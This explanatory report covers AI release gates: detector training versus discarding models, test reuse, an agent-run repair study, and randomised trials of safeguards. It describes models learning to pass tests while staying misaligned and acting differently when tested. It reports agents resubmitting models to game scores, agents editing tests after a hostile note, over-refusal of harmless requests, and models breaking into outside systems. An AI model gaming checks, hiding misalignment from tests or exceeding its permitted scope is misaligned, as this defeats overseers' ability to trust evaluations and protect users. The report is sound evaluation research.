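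In MacDermott's example, only 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, and the detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards each model that fails and tries another idea at random, half of the models that pass are aligned, because every 100 ideas produce, on average, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models that pass. If the developer instead adds a penalty for failing the detector to the training objective, MacDermott expects only about 10% of the resulting models to be aligned.

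The first figure follows from Bayes' rule, but the second is, as he says, a judgement about how training works. He assumes that a misaligned model that fails needs only a small change in its weights to pass while staying misaligned, so training would find that change before the larger one that makes the model aligned.

He compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker, and who test candidates by asking them to translate one sentence. Alice asks passers-by without warning, so whoever succeeds probably speaks French. Bob first puts up a poster with the sentence and the prize, and the first person to walk past looks up the translation.

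MacDermott was answering the claim that a company that detects misalignment must either pause or train against the detector. The company can also discard the model, though this may help only a little. For example, if 1% of models are aligned and the detector passes them only twice as often as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. He also grants that real developers use earlier scores to choose what to try next. This is a step towards training on the test, but he considers it much less harmful than training on it directly.

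A commenter on MacDermott's post objected that training ideas may succeed or fail together, with almost none working if alignment is hard. The same problem affects the 6.5% in the table. If what makes a model unacceptable lies in the recipe (the data and methods that all of a developer's runs share), a new run only tests the same recipe again. The figure is then 12.6% if the developer accepts any pass within three runs, and 20% if it trains new models until one passes. MacDermott agreed that discarding helps only when some ideas work and others don't, but he expects that to be true even if alignment is easy.

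### When retraining is the better choice

Another forum post, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes any general rule against retraining. It argues that training on a test changes both the base rate of acceptable models and the quality of the test. After a model passes, the odds that it is acceptable equal the odds before the test multiplied by P(pass | acceptable) / P(pass | unacceptable).

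In the example, the odds before the test are 4 to 1 and the ratio is 0.90/0.25, or 3.6. The odds after a pass are therefore 14.4 to 1, so 6.5% of passing models are unacceptable, as before. Suppose that training on the test halves the base rate to 10% but doubles the miss rate to 50%. The odds become 9 × 1.8, or 16.2 to 1, and 5.8% of passing models are unacceptable. Retraining is then slightly better than discarding, even though the test has become much weaker. If the miss rate rises to 75% instead, 8.5% of passing models are unacceptable and discarding is better.

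A developer could estimate these effects by training a small model against one of several detectors. The developer would then measure how often the bad behaviour still occurs, to see how far the base rate fell, and how well the other detectors still catch it, to see whether the model also learned to hide it.

Discarding failed models can also be expensive. Under MacDermott's assumptions only 18% of runs pass, so a developer needs five or six runs on average to get one release. That is affordable for a short fine-tuning job but not for a large training run, for which the reply's illustrative figure is $10 billion. A company that can pay for only one such run may have to keep a model that fails, so it gains more from improving its first attempt than from preserving the test. The post recommends using cheap throwaway runs to learn which training methods produce bad models. It also favours testing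 and discarding early in training, when the model is less able to fake a pass.

Retraining is most promising when the developer knows what caused the failure, but the cause can be hard to find. In its alignment assessment of the 2026 cybersecurity incidents, in which its models broke into outside systems, Anthropic reports that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe and that it could not find a single root cause. It did find that biased reasoning had become less common over successive models, and it suspects that updated training environments are responsible. If they are, the change in training was a real repair, but successive models also differ in other ways that could explain the decline.

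Anthropic has since added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted scope. If it also trains models on such exercises, passing them will be weaker evidence that the models have learned to respect limits in general, and the company will need a different test to check this.

### How a test wears out through reuse

Developers who use each test score to decide what to try next can fit a model to the test, even if they never train it on the test's questions.

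Statisticians have long known a version of this problem. In a 1983 simulation, David Freedman picked out the variables that seemed to predict an outcome and then ran a regression on the same data. The regression showed significant relationships although none existed. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues began a formal study of data reuse in which earlier results shape later analyses in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). A follow-up, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), deals with holdout sets, the data that researchers keep back from training to check a model. A holdout gives an unbiased estimate the first time it is used, but once its results influence the next model, that model is no longer independent of it.

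In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) show how much repeated testing can inflate a score, using an attack on the leaderboard of a machine learning competition. The attacker has to guess 12,000 yes-or-no labels, and the organiser computes the public score from 4,000 of them. The attacker submits many lists of random guesses, keeps the lists that score better than chance, and takes a majority vote among them on each label. Each of these lists matches slightly more than half of the scored labels, and the vote adds up these small advantages. By a standard approximation, 500 random lists are enough for the combined list to appear about 58% correct. Its accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stays at 50%, because the attacker has learned nothing about the task.

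Reusing a test set can do much less damage in practice. Blum and Hardt also examined a contest on predicting photo quality, with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams, and found little overfitting. The differences between public and final scores were no larger than chance would produce. They suggest that reuse does little damage when people only check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best.

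Their own scheme, the Ladder, builds in that restraint by reporting a new score only if the submission beats the competitor's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, which compares a model's average result on the training data with its result on the holdout. If the two are close, the analyst gets the training result and so learns only that they agree. If they differ, the analyst gets the holdout result with random noise added, and the comparison counts toward a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, the method returns no more results.

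Both schemes limit how much a developer learns from each attempt. Dwork and colleagues prove that the chance of a misleading result is at most the chance on a fresh test multiplied by the number of feedback histories the developer could have seen. A developer who sees only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass has one possible history before a third attempt, namely two failures. With a score from 1 to 100 after each attempt, there could be 10,000. A gate should therefore return only as much detail as the decision requires. Limiting feedback protects against fitting a model to particular questions, but it doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing or the model distinguishes the test from real use.

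### A repair study with tests kept out of reach

Researchers can measure whether retraining removes a failure or only teaches the model to pass the test. The largest attempt so far is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026 by Chen, Wen and Kirchner from work in Anthropic's fellowship programme. In *A3* (2026), Zhang, Sleight and Benton had already used an AI agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and a type of jailbreak through fine-tuning.

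Chen and colleagues had AI agents repair ten kinds of failure in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents used the scores to plan their next attempt. They knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test questions. One more benchmark for each failure was hidden from them entirely.

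| Failure | What the model does | Hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | New dataset with repeated pushback |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a disguised harmful request | New type of disguise, new grader |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions planted in its data | Tasks for an agent with tools |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage | Other games from the same benchmark |
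| Deception | States what it knows to be false | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | Checking of summaries |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | New format and occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | Another part of the same benchmark |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the real goal | Choices in text adventures |
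| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | Science questions |

The main study measured success on tests kept out of the repair work. For all ten failures, the method with the best visible score also beat the untreated model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers then chose whichever leading method did best on the hidden benchmark and tested it with Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the conversation. The repaired models did better on almost every failure and conversation length. The Petri results are cleaner evidence than the hidden benchmark scores because they played no part in choosing the method. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

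The most useful result for a gate comes from a version of the experiment with less varied tests, in which agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect score on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the figures were −11.9% and 2.0%, meaning the model got worse on one and barely improved on the other. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark had similar results, with almost no average gain on tests they hadn't seen. A developer who retrains a model on the one test it failed could easily end up close to the 20% in the table.

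Even with several benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean a better model. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception. But in the Petri audits, where 10 is worst and 1 is best, the winning deception method lowered the score only from 7.5 to about 5.7, a little over a quarter of the possible improvement. A method from the middle of the ranking did about as well, at 5.4. One from the bottom scored 8.1, worse than the unrepaired model, although its benchmark score had risen slightly. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, so it is still unclear whether gains level off in the upper half of the ranking.

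Repairs can also make a model worse in other ways. All ten winning methods lowered the model's score on following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. These models still passed the study's check on general ability, which could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. In two of the three single-benchmark jailbreak experiments, the methods with the largest gains often also taught the model to refuse harmless requests. A separate check caught these methods, but a gate without one would have passed them.

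The agents sometimes tried the retesting policy on their own. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods as cheating, and in 26 of these an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One of these reruns was the only flagged method to reach the top three of its ranking.

In a final experiment, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The repaired model reached an alignment score of 65%, against 72% for the released model. The agents were optimising the Petri score directly, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the audits in the main study. The researchers did not test whether any of the repairs survive long further training, or compare repairing a model with discarding it.

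### A procedure for models that fail

A developer can retrain a failed model and still keep a trustworthy test if it plans for failure in advance:

1. Before the first test, prepare a second evaluation of the same requirement, with different questions, another format and, if possible, another grader. Seal it by giving it to people who take no part in training.
2. After a failure, record whether the next step is to discard, retest or retrain, and why. Allow a retest only for a fault that staff can demonstrate without looking at the score, such as a crashed server.
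3. If the choice is to retrain, use the first evaluation freely to find and repair the cause. Write down the repair and the expected result before testing again.
4. Choose the final candidate, then run the sealed evaluation on it once. Report only whether it passed.
5. If it fails, treat the sealed evaluation as used. It can join the repair material, and another attempt needs a new one.

Pollanen notes that his formula for a gate's reliability covers a candidate drawn before testing, not a winner picked afterwards from those that passed, so choosing the candidate first matters.

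Suppose that the sealed evaluation has the same error rates as the first evaluation had before retraining. If retraining repaired nothing, all 100 models pass the first evaluation, but the sealed one still cuts the unacceptable share to 6.5%, the same as if the developer had discarded every model that failed. If retraining repaired half of the 15 unacceptable models that had failed, the share is 3.8%. The developer therefore benefits from real repairs and has some protection against models that have only learned to pass the first evaluation. The protection is weaker if both evaluations miss the same problems.

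A sealed evaluation should be protected by more than trust. Chen and colleagues kept the hidden data under a separate user account and gave the agents no permission to read it. A company could go further and have an outside tester hold the sealed evaluation.

The log has to cover every attempt, including abandoned checkpoints and runs staff considered informal. Without a complete log, a pass on the third try looks the same as a pass on the first. In the retesting example, the chance that the model is unacceptable is 80% after a pass on the third try, compared with 6.5% after a pass on the first.

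The developer should also set the number of retries before testing starts. If repairs have no effect and each attempt uses a new sealed evaluation with independent errors, the share of passing models that are unacceptable is 6.5% with one attempt, 9.9% with two and 12.6% with three. Under these conditions, a model that has failed twice has a 93% chance of being unacceptable, so the developer should discard it. The developer should also change the recipe before training another model, since one trained with the old recipe may have the same flaw.

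## Testing a gate by random assignment

A developer can test whether a gate makes users better off by randomly choosing where it applies and comparing the outcomes. A sealed evaluation can't show this.

### What chance can decide

A developer can randomise at four points, and each comparison identifies a different effect.

| What chance decides | Effect identified | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a candidate goes through the gate | The whole gate: test, decision and action | Needs many candidates |
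| Whether a candidate that failed receives the triggered action | The action, for candidates that fail | Staff know which untreated candidates failed |
| Which users get the gated version of a model | The restriction or repair, for users of that model | One model, however many users |
| Whether someone intervenes at a given step of a task | The intervention, in that situation | Little bearing on release decisions |

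If the developer randomises candidates after training, the trial doesn't measure any effect the gate has on how carefully teams train their models. To include that effect, the developer has to randomly assign each project to the gate or to no gate before training starts, and tell the team which it is.

Randomising only the candidates that fail the gate requires far fewer candidates than randomising all of them. In the example with 100 candidates, 23 fail and 15 of those are unacceptable. Suppose that retraining repairs half of the 15. Across all candidates, the unacceptable share falls from 20% to 12.5%, and a trial needs about 758 candidates to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Among the failed candidates alone, the share falls from 65% to 33%, and a trial needs only 72 of them for the same chance of detection. The developer would have to test about 313 candidates to find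 those 72. Candidates that pass are released in both groups, so including them only adds noise to the comparison.

Medical researchers use a similar design to compare two tests. They give both tests to every patient and randomise only the patients whose results disagree. *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* develops this design further. Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson (2012), in *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials*, object that staff then know the results conflict, which could affect treatment and recruitment. Similarly, a developer that knowingly released a failed model would probably watch it closely, so the model might do less harm than it would have with no gate.

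Random disclosure avoids this. Evaluators test every candidate but reveal the results for only half of them, chosen at random, and the developer handles the rest as if no gate existed. *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* describes a medical version with a single test. When the evaluators later open the hidden results, they can see how models that failed went on to behave. Normally they can't observe this, because a working gate keeps those models out of use (the problem of selective labels). But the evaluators would have to stay silent about a model they knew had failed.

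A popular model has millions of users, so randomising them gives precise results, and online services already keep holdout groups for this purpose. But the comparison covers only one model. It could show that restricting this model reduced harmful answers to its users, but not whether the gate picks the right models to restrict. It would also miss harm to people outside the trial, such as people defrauded by a user of the unrestricted version.

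### Medical trials that test and act

*Test-treatment RCTs are susceptible to bias* explains that medical trials which randomise patients to different tests, or to a test or no test, compare entire pathways of care. These trials therefore measure more than a test's accuracy.

Rodger and colleagues give an example from the diagnosis of blood clots in the leg. One group of patients had an ultrasound scan followed by a blood test called D-dimer, while the other had repeated ultrasound scans. The strategy with the blood test found 4% more clots, but the groups did not differ in important clinical outcomes, probably because the extra clots were small ones in the calf that would have done no harm. An AI evaluation could similarly look better because it flags more flaws, even if the extra flaws would never have mattered to users.

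Routine testing before cataract surgery is closer to a release gate, because doctors check the patient before allowing the operation. According to the *3rd Guideline for Perioperative Cardiovascular Evaluation of the Brazilian Society of Cardiology*, three randomised trials with 21,531 patients found similar complication rates with and without the tests. Testing multiplied costs by 2.5. *Barriers to reducing preoperative testing for low-risk surgical procedures* reports that many hospitals nevertheless keep routine testing as a "fail-safe", apparently because they believe more information makes patients safer. The surgery is low-risk, so the tests had little harm to prevent. The result is a warning about gates where unacceptable models are rare, but has less bearing where they are common.

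Studies of software that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury show why random assignment matters. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that seven of ten non-randomised studies found better outcomes for patients. Three randomised trials found less benefit, and one of them found higher death rates with alerts in non-teaching hospitals. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. The alerts were associated with more visits from kidney specialists, more dialysis and a lower risk of the injury getting worse, but not with fewer deaths.

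Many trials of tests are too small to show whether the test has an effect. In *Systematic survey of randomized trials evaluating the impact of alternative diagnostic strategies*, El Dib, Tikkinen and colleagues (2017) found a statistically significant effect on mortality in only 1 of the 41 trials that reported mortality, and on illness in 11 of the 63 that reported illness. A non-significant result in a small trial is weak evidence that the test has no effect.

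Even a large trial of a medical test is hard to interpret if it finds no effect. The test may have been no more accurate than the alternative, doctors may have made poor use of the results, or the treatment may not have worked. In a gate trial, a developer can tell these explanations apart if it records every score, every decision, whether staff carried out the action, and what happened afterwards. It should also include inconclusive tests when it measures the gate's effect. Rodger and colleagues call this "intention-to-test" analysis in medicine, where patients stay in their assigned group even if their test failed or couldn't take place.

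### Why frontier models cannot fill such a trial

Suppose a developer wants to detect a fall in the unacceptable share of released models from 20% to 6.5%, the full effect of the gate in the example. It wants an 80% chance of detecting this fall (the trial's power), and a 5% risk of a false positive if the gate does nothing. A standard formula gives the number of released models that each arm, or group, of the trial needs:

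n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.20, p₂ is 0.065 and p̄ is their average, so the trial needs about 98 releases per arm. Since only 77% of candidates pass the gate, the gated arm would need about 127 candidates to yield that many. A developer that released ten models a year would take almost 20 years to finish the trial, and by then it would have replaced both the test and the training methods many times.

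Those figures are optimistic because they assume that someone can tell without error which released models are unacceptable, and that a developer without a gate would release everything. If staff would have withheld half of the unacceptable models on their own judgement, the fall is only from 11.1% to 6.5%, and each arm needs about 590 released models.

The developer could instead count unacceptable releases per candidate, so that blocked models stay in the analysis. The comparison is then 20% against 5%, and 76 candidates per arm are enough. But a gate that blocked every model would score perfectly on this measure, so the developer would also have to count the acceptable models that each arm released.

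Experiments on people who use AI have similar limits. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts about trials of how access to AI changes human performance. The median trial had 110 participants. A trial of that size, split into two equal arms, has at least an 80% chance of detecting a fall from a rate of 20% only if the rate drops to about 3% or lower.

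### Small models, checkpoints and single runs

Researchers who can't afford repeated experiments on large models use cheaper substitutes. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that each substitute relies on an assumption that may be false. They ask of any such study whether the sample gives a reliable estimate, whether the estimate reflects a causal effect, whether the effect carries over to the model of interest, and whether the study changed and measured the right things.

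Small models do well on the first two questions because a developer can train hundreds and randomise them properly. In the repair study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, each attempt took about 30 minutes on one chip, so 225 such attempts would take roughly 113 hours of chip time. But the results may not hold for larger models. König and colleagues cite a case in which small models accurately predicted the performance of one with 67 billion parameters, using a thousandth of the computing power. Most successes of this kind, however, concern the error rate in pretraining, which changes smoothly with size, whereas some behaviours appear only above a certain size. A gate that works on small models might therefore fail on a large one that can detect that it is being tested, and only experiments at larger scale can check this.

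Small models also make some randomisation unnecessary. If a developer can safely run every candidate in a closed environment, it can see which ones the gate would have blocked and how each would have behaved. It then knows the outcome of both releasing and discarding each candidate, at least if those are the gate's only options. Random assignment remains useful when the gate changes the models, for instance through retraining.

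Using several checkpoints from each large run as candidates reduces the number of runs a trial needs, but less than proportionally, because checkpoints from the same run are alike. Suppose each run yields ten checkpoints, the developer assigns whole runs to an arm, and the correlation between the outcomes of checkpoints from the same run is 0.5. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5. Each arm then needs 539 checkpoints from 54 runs instead of 98 independent models, so using ten checkpoints per run cuts the number of runs by less than half.

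Randomly assigning checkpoints within a run creates a different problem, because each checkpoint develops from the one before. If the gate causes retraining at the third checkpoint, the fourth inherits the change even if it was assigned to the arm without the gate. The developer can avoid this by copying a checkpoint and continuing training along two branches, only one of which has the gate. The branches start out identical, but comparing them measures only the gate's effect after the split.

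König and colleagues warn that training added to an existing model may differ from the training it is supposed to represent. They give an example from privacy research, where researchers often measure how much a model memorises by fine-tuning it several times on the same private text. Models usually see a text only once in pretraining and forget much of it, so these experiments overstate how much private data leaks. Similarly, a flaw that researchers plant by fine-tuning may be easier to find or remove than one that arose during pretraining, so a gate could look better in the experiment than in use.

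The cheapest substitute randomises parts of a single training run. Researchers randomly choose which documents to include in the training data, then compare how the model handles the included and excluded sets. A developer could study a data filter this way by applying it to a random half of the documents it flags. The difficulty is interference, where treating one unit changes the outcome of another. All the documents shape the same model, so removing one harmful text may also weaken what the model learns from another that stays in. If so, the comparison understates the filter's effect. König and colleagues note that studies of single runs have seldom discussed this problem. The result is also an average over documents in one run, and it does not show whether the finished model should be released.

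### Randomising review within a task

The shortage of units disappears inside a task, because an agent makes many decisions and can attempt the same task repeatedly. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, use this to estimate when a review helps. Their main experiment uses τ-bench Retail, a benchmark in which an agent handles the requests of a shop's simulated customers. The agent acts through tool calls, such as looking up an account or cancelling an order. Each proposed call goes through the same steps:

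1. The software holds the call and records everything that has happened so far.
2. With probability 1/2 it executes the call directly. Otherwise, it sends the call to a reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.
3. The reviewer sees the shop's policy, the conversation and the proposed call, but cannot search the database. It approves the call, replaces it or suggests a question for the customer.
4. The agent carries on, and its next proposal gets a new random assignment.

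When the conversation ends, the benchmark checks whether the agent completed the task. The outcome Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Sawarni and colleagues define the effect of one review, given the history h up to that call, as

b(h; π) = E[Y(review now, then π) − Y(no review now, then π) | h]

where π is the rule for later reviews. They estimate two versions, one in which later reviews stay random and one in which there are none. The first needs few assumptions. Because chance alone decides which calls get a review, the average difference in success after reviewed and unreviewed calls of the same kind is an estimate of the effect. The researchers also use predictions of success to reduce noise, but the estimate stays unbiased even if these predictions are wrong.

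The gain from a review policy π is V(π) − V(never review), where V is the success rate when the agent works under a given policy from start to finish. One such policy is to review every order cancellation and nothing else.

This gain can be smaller or larger than the sum of the effects of single reviews. Suppose an agent picks the wrong order in 40% of tasks, and a review of either its first or its second call would catch the mistake. Reviewing either call alone raises success by 40 percentage points, but reviewing both also raises it by 40 points, not 80. The gain is larger than the sum if an agent always gets two calls wrong and needs both right, because reviewing only one call doesn't raise success at all, while reviewing both makes every task succeed. A review can also change which calls the agent makes next and how many it makes.

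Estimating the gain is harder for another reason. In a task with ten calls, random assignment matches any given policy throughout only once in 1,024 runs, so 2,280 runs would contain about two matches. Sawarni and colleagues therefore model how the effect of a review depends on 24 features of the situation, including the proposed tool and any earlier errors. They then adjust the outcome of every run:

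V(π) = E[Y + Σ(π(Hₜ) − Aₜ)·b(Hₜ; π)]

Aₜ is 1 if call t was reviewed and 0 if not, and π(Hₜ) is 1 if the policy would have reviewed it. The formula adds the effect of each review that the policy would have made but the random assignment left out, and subtracts the effect of each review that was randomly assigned but that the policy would not have made. Each effect is calculated as if later calls follow the policy, so none is counted twice. The answer is reliable only if the model of these effects is right.

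The researchers ran each of 228 tasks ten times with each of two agents, for a total of 2,280 runs per agent. For the agent built on GPT-5 nano, reviews improved success both for calls that read information and for calls that changed records. The 95% confidence intervals were above zero for order cancellations and item changes, but the interval for payment changes included zero. For the agent built on Claude Haiku 5.5, the average effect across all calls that read information was close to zero, although reviewing calls for account details helped.

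For GPT-5 nano, they also estimated the gains from nine policies, each of which reviewed one kind of call. All nine estimates were positive. To check them, the researchers ran the agent 456 more times under each policy, for a total of 4,104 runs. The model had used the same 2,280 runs for all nine estimates. The direct estimates were also all positive, and eight fell within the model's confidence intervals. The check is fairly loose, however, because with 456 runs per policy, the difference between two success rates has a margin of error of up to about 6.5 percentage points.

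Analyzing narrow groups of calls can reveal where reviews help, but it also raises the risk of chance findings. On a second benchmark, ToolSandbox, reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls about time and calculations raised the score by 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, reviewing calls to one tool that builds timestamps raised it by 6.9 points (95% interval 1.2 to 12.6). But the researchers examined 49 groups without correcting for the number of comparisons, so two or three intervals would be expected to exclude zero even if reviews had no effect. They recommend testing such findings in a new trial with the comparison fixed in advance.

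They also randomised an attack instead of a safeguard. After a failed attempt at a coding problem, an agent built on Qwen3.5 Flash received either a neutral note or a hostile one that encouraged it to break the rules by editing the tests. The hostile note raised the rate of detected violations by 5.7 percentage points (2.3 to 9.2) when at least 80% of the tests already passed, and by 0.3 points (−1.7 to 2.2) when fewer than half passed. A developer who can review only some agents could therefore concentrate on those that already pass most of their tests.

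These results are more favourable to intervention than those of Vasudev and colleagues, whose critic made agents that usually succeed do worse. That critic could only undo a step or add a warning, whereas GPT-6 Luna could replace a bad call with a better one. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a stronger model's help rather than from the checking. Sawarni and colleagues note that their agents are small and that these benchmarks may be too easy for the strongest models.

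No score triggers the reviews in this experiment, so it doesn't test a gate directly. But if a critic scored every call's risk before the random assignment, researchers could estimate the gain from reviewing only calls above a given score. They could also compare several thresholds using the same runs.

### Spillover and blinding

A trial of a gate can understate the gate's benefit even if the randomisation is sound. If engineers learn from a failed model in the gated arm and fix the same flaw in the ungated arm, the arms become more alike. If these fixes cut the unacceptable share in the ungated arm from 20% to 13%, while the gated arm stays at 6.5%, the measured benefit would be 6.5 percentage points instead of 13.5.

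*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing units of randomisation that fit how such influence spreads. The guide concerns trials that give people access to AI, but its advice also applies to testing gates. If engineers share lessons within a team, the developer should assign whole teams. This leaves fewer independent units, so the trial must be larger. A developer that intends to give every team the gate can instead randomise the order in which they start. This is a form of phased rollout, which Paskov and colleagues list as a possible solution. Teams that start later serve as concurrent controls for those that start earlier.

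Sawarni and colleagues assume that one run doesn't influence another. This is reasonable for separate simulated conversations, but agents that share a memory or a codebase could carry the effects of a review from one run to another. A provider may also update the model partway through a trial, which threatens the comparison, so the guide recommends fixing the version for the duration.

Graders shouldn't know which arm a model belongs to. A grader who knows that a model passed the gate may judge its borderline answers more leniently. The developer can remove version names and review notes before grading, use the same grader for both arms, and shuffle the answers from both arms together. It can then ask the graders to guess the arm. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed. Blinding often fails when the gate restricts a model, because graders can recognize the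 restricted version by its refusals. A fixed rule for what counts as harm helps in that case, as does an automatic check like the one in τ-bench.

Blinding the staff who act on the score is harder, because a team has to know that its model failed to retrain it. Doctors in test-treatment trials usually know the test result for the same reason. Staff can give the two arms different amounts of attention, so the developer should record any extra monitoring or repairs in both arms.

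### Withholding a safeguard

The main ethical objection is that a trial deliberately leaves some people without a protection. In medicine, according to Rodger and colleagues, researchers may not assign patients to a test they know to be inferior. There must be real uncertainty about which option is better, which is called equipoise. People harmed by a released model may also never have heard of the trial, so they could not have refused to take part as patients can.

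Uncertainty about a safeguard is sometimes justified. The kidney alerts seemed harmless, yet one trial linked them to more deaths in some hospitals. But when a gate blocks models likely to cause severe harm, the developer can't claim to be uncertain about releasing the ones that fail.

The developer can limit the harm by randomising only the models it is unsure about releasing. Suppose again that the loss from a bad release is 50 times the benefit B of a good one, so that release is worthwhile only if the chance of the model being unacceptable is below 1.96%. Releasing a model with a 3% chance of being unacceptable has an expected net loss of 0.53B. For one of the 23 models that failed the single test, which have a 65% chance, the expected net loss is about 32B, or about 60 times as much.

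When a safeguard is too scarce to cover everyone, assigning it at random need not take protection away from anyone. If staff can review only 30% of flagged calls and nobody knows a better way to choose them, the developer can select calls at random and use the unreviewed ones as a control group. A developer can also keep its usual safeguards in both arms and randomise only an additional gate. The trial then measures how much the new gate adds to existing protection, which is often what the developer needs to know.

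Even models that clearly failed the evaluation can be tried in a sandbox, a closed environment where a model can't affect the outside world. The results may be less realistic, though, because a model that recognizes it is being tested may behave differently than it would in deployment.

Randomising borderline candidates estimates the gate's effect only for models near the threshold, where a wrong decision matters least. The estimate may provide little information about the gate's effect on models that fail badly. Comparing candidates just above and just below the threshold has the same limit but does not require random assignment.

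## Estimating a gate's effect without random assignment

Most gates apply to every candidate, so researchers have to estimate their effect from ordinary records. Those records don't show whether withholding a model was right, because a withheld model has no users.

### Outcomes that the gate removes

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this gap in bail decisions. The court learns whether a defendant would return for the hearing only if the judge releases the defendant before trial. The known outcomes, or labels, therefore cover only defendants whom judges chose to release, who are not a random sample of all defendants. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) points out that the data for judging a new decision system come from the existing system that the new one is supposed to improve.

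In the example with 100 candidates, 77 pass and 5 of those are unacceptable. The developer withholds the other 23 and does not know that 15 of them are unacceptable. From its records, the number could be anything from 0 to 23, so if it had released all 100, between 5% and 28% of them would have been unacceptable. With the gate, 6.5% of the released candidates are unacceptable. The gate effect could therefore be anything from a rise of 1.5 percentage points to a fall of 21.5. If the developer assumes that failed candidates are at least as likely to be unacceptable as those that passed, it can rule out a rise, but the effect could still be zero.

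*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two assumptions that together allow a single estimate instead of a range. The first is that the decision is unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same recorded information. The second, called overlap or positivity, is that every kind of case has some chance of release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that overlap rarely holds, because the people deciding never release cases that look clearly bad to them.

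A gate with a fixed threshold and no overrides satisfies the first assumption, because the recorded score determines every decision, but violates the second, because no candidate below the threshold is released. Overrides make it possible to observe some outcomes below the threshold, but executives usually have reasons for an override that the score doesn't capture. Suppose they release the 4 most reassuring of the 23 failed models, and 1 of the 4 proves unacceptable. Applying that 25% rate to all 23 would put the gate effect at about 4 points instead of 13.5. According to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), ignoring such unrecorded reasons leads to misleading evaluations.

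A developer can recover some of the missing outcomes by letting staff use a model that failed the gate, under supervision. This assumes that staff use the model much as the public would, but they probably use it more for coding and less for fraud. Some models may also be too dangerous for internal use.

Simulated deployment can estimate the outcome for every candidate, but the developer has to assume that the simulation is as accurate for models that failed the gate as for released ones, and cannot check this assumption.

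Lakkaraju and colleagues use a third source of evidence, the differences in strictness between judges. Suppose a rota assigns candidate models to two reviewers, so that both see a similar mix. Of every 100 candidates each one reviews, the lenient reviewer releases 90, 13 of them unacceptable, and the strict reviewer releases 70, 3 of them unacceptable. If the lenient reviewer would have released everything the strict one did, the strict reviewer's extra caution holds back 20 models, 10 unacceptable and 10 acceptable.

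A researcher can also use these records to compare a test score with the strict reviewer's judgement, a method that Lakkaraju and colleagues call contraction. The researcher starts with the lenient reviewer's 90 releases, whose outcomes are known, and removes the 20 with the worst scores. If fewer than 3 of the remaining 70 are unacceptable, selecting by score did better than the strict reviewer. The method requires that candidates were assigned to reviewers without regard to risk, and it gives no information about the 10 that even the lenient reviewer withheld. A developer with a single release committee has no differences between reviewers to use.

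### Comparing candidates just above and just below the threshold

Two candidates that score 79 and 81 on a test are probably much alike, but only the second passes a gate with a threshold of 80. A regression discontinuity design uses candidates that narrowly fail as a comparison group for those that narrowly pass. The psychologists Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell introduced the design in 1960, when they compared students who had narrowly won an academic award with students who had narrowly missed it.

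The researcher plots the outcome against the score, fits a line or curve on each side of the threshold, and measures the gap where the two meet it:

effect at the threshold = expected outcome just on the failing side − expected outcome just on the passing side

The gap measures the effect of the triggered action if outcomes would otherwise have changed smoothly with the score. This assumption fails if something else changes at the threshold, or if developers can precisely control which side a candidate falls on.

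A regression discontinuity design, which produced the estimate for Wisconsin's school warning system, needs a threshold, a score for each case, and outcomes on both sides of the threshold. Gates have a written threshold and a recorded score for each candidate, but if a gate withholds every model that fails, there are no outcomes on the failing side. The design can work only if failed models still reach users in some form, for example after retraining or with restricted access.

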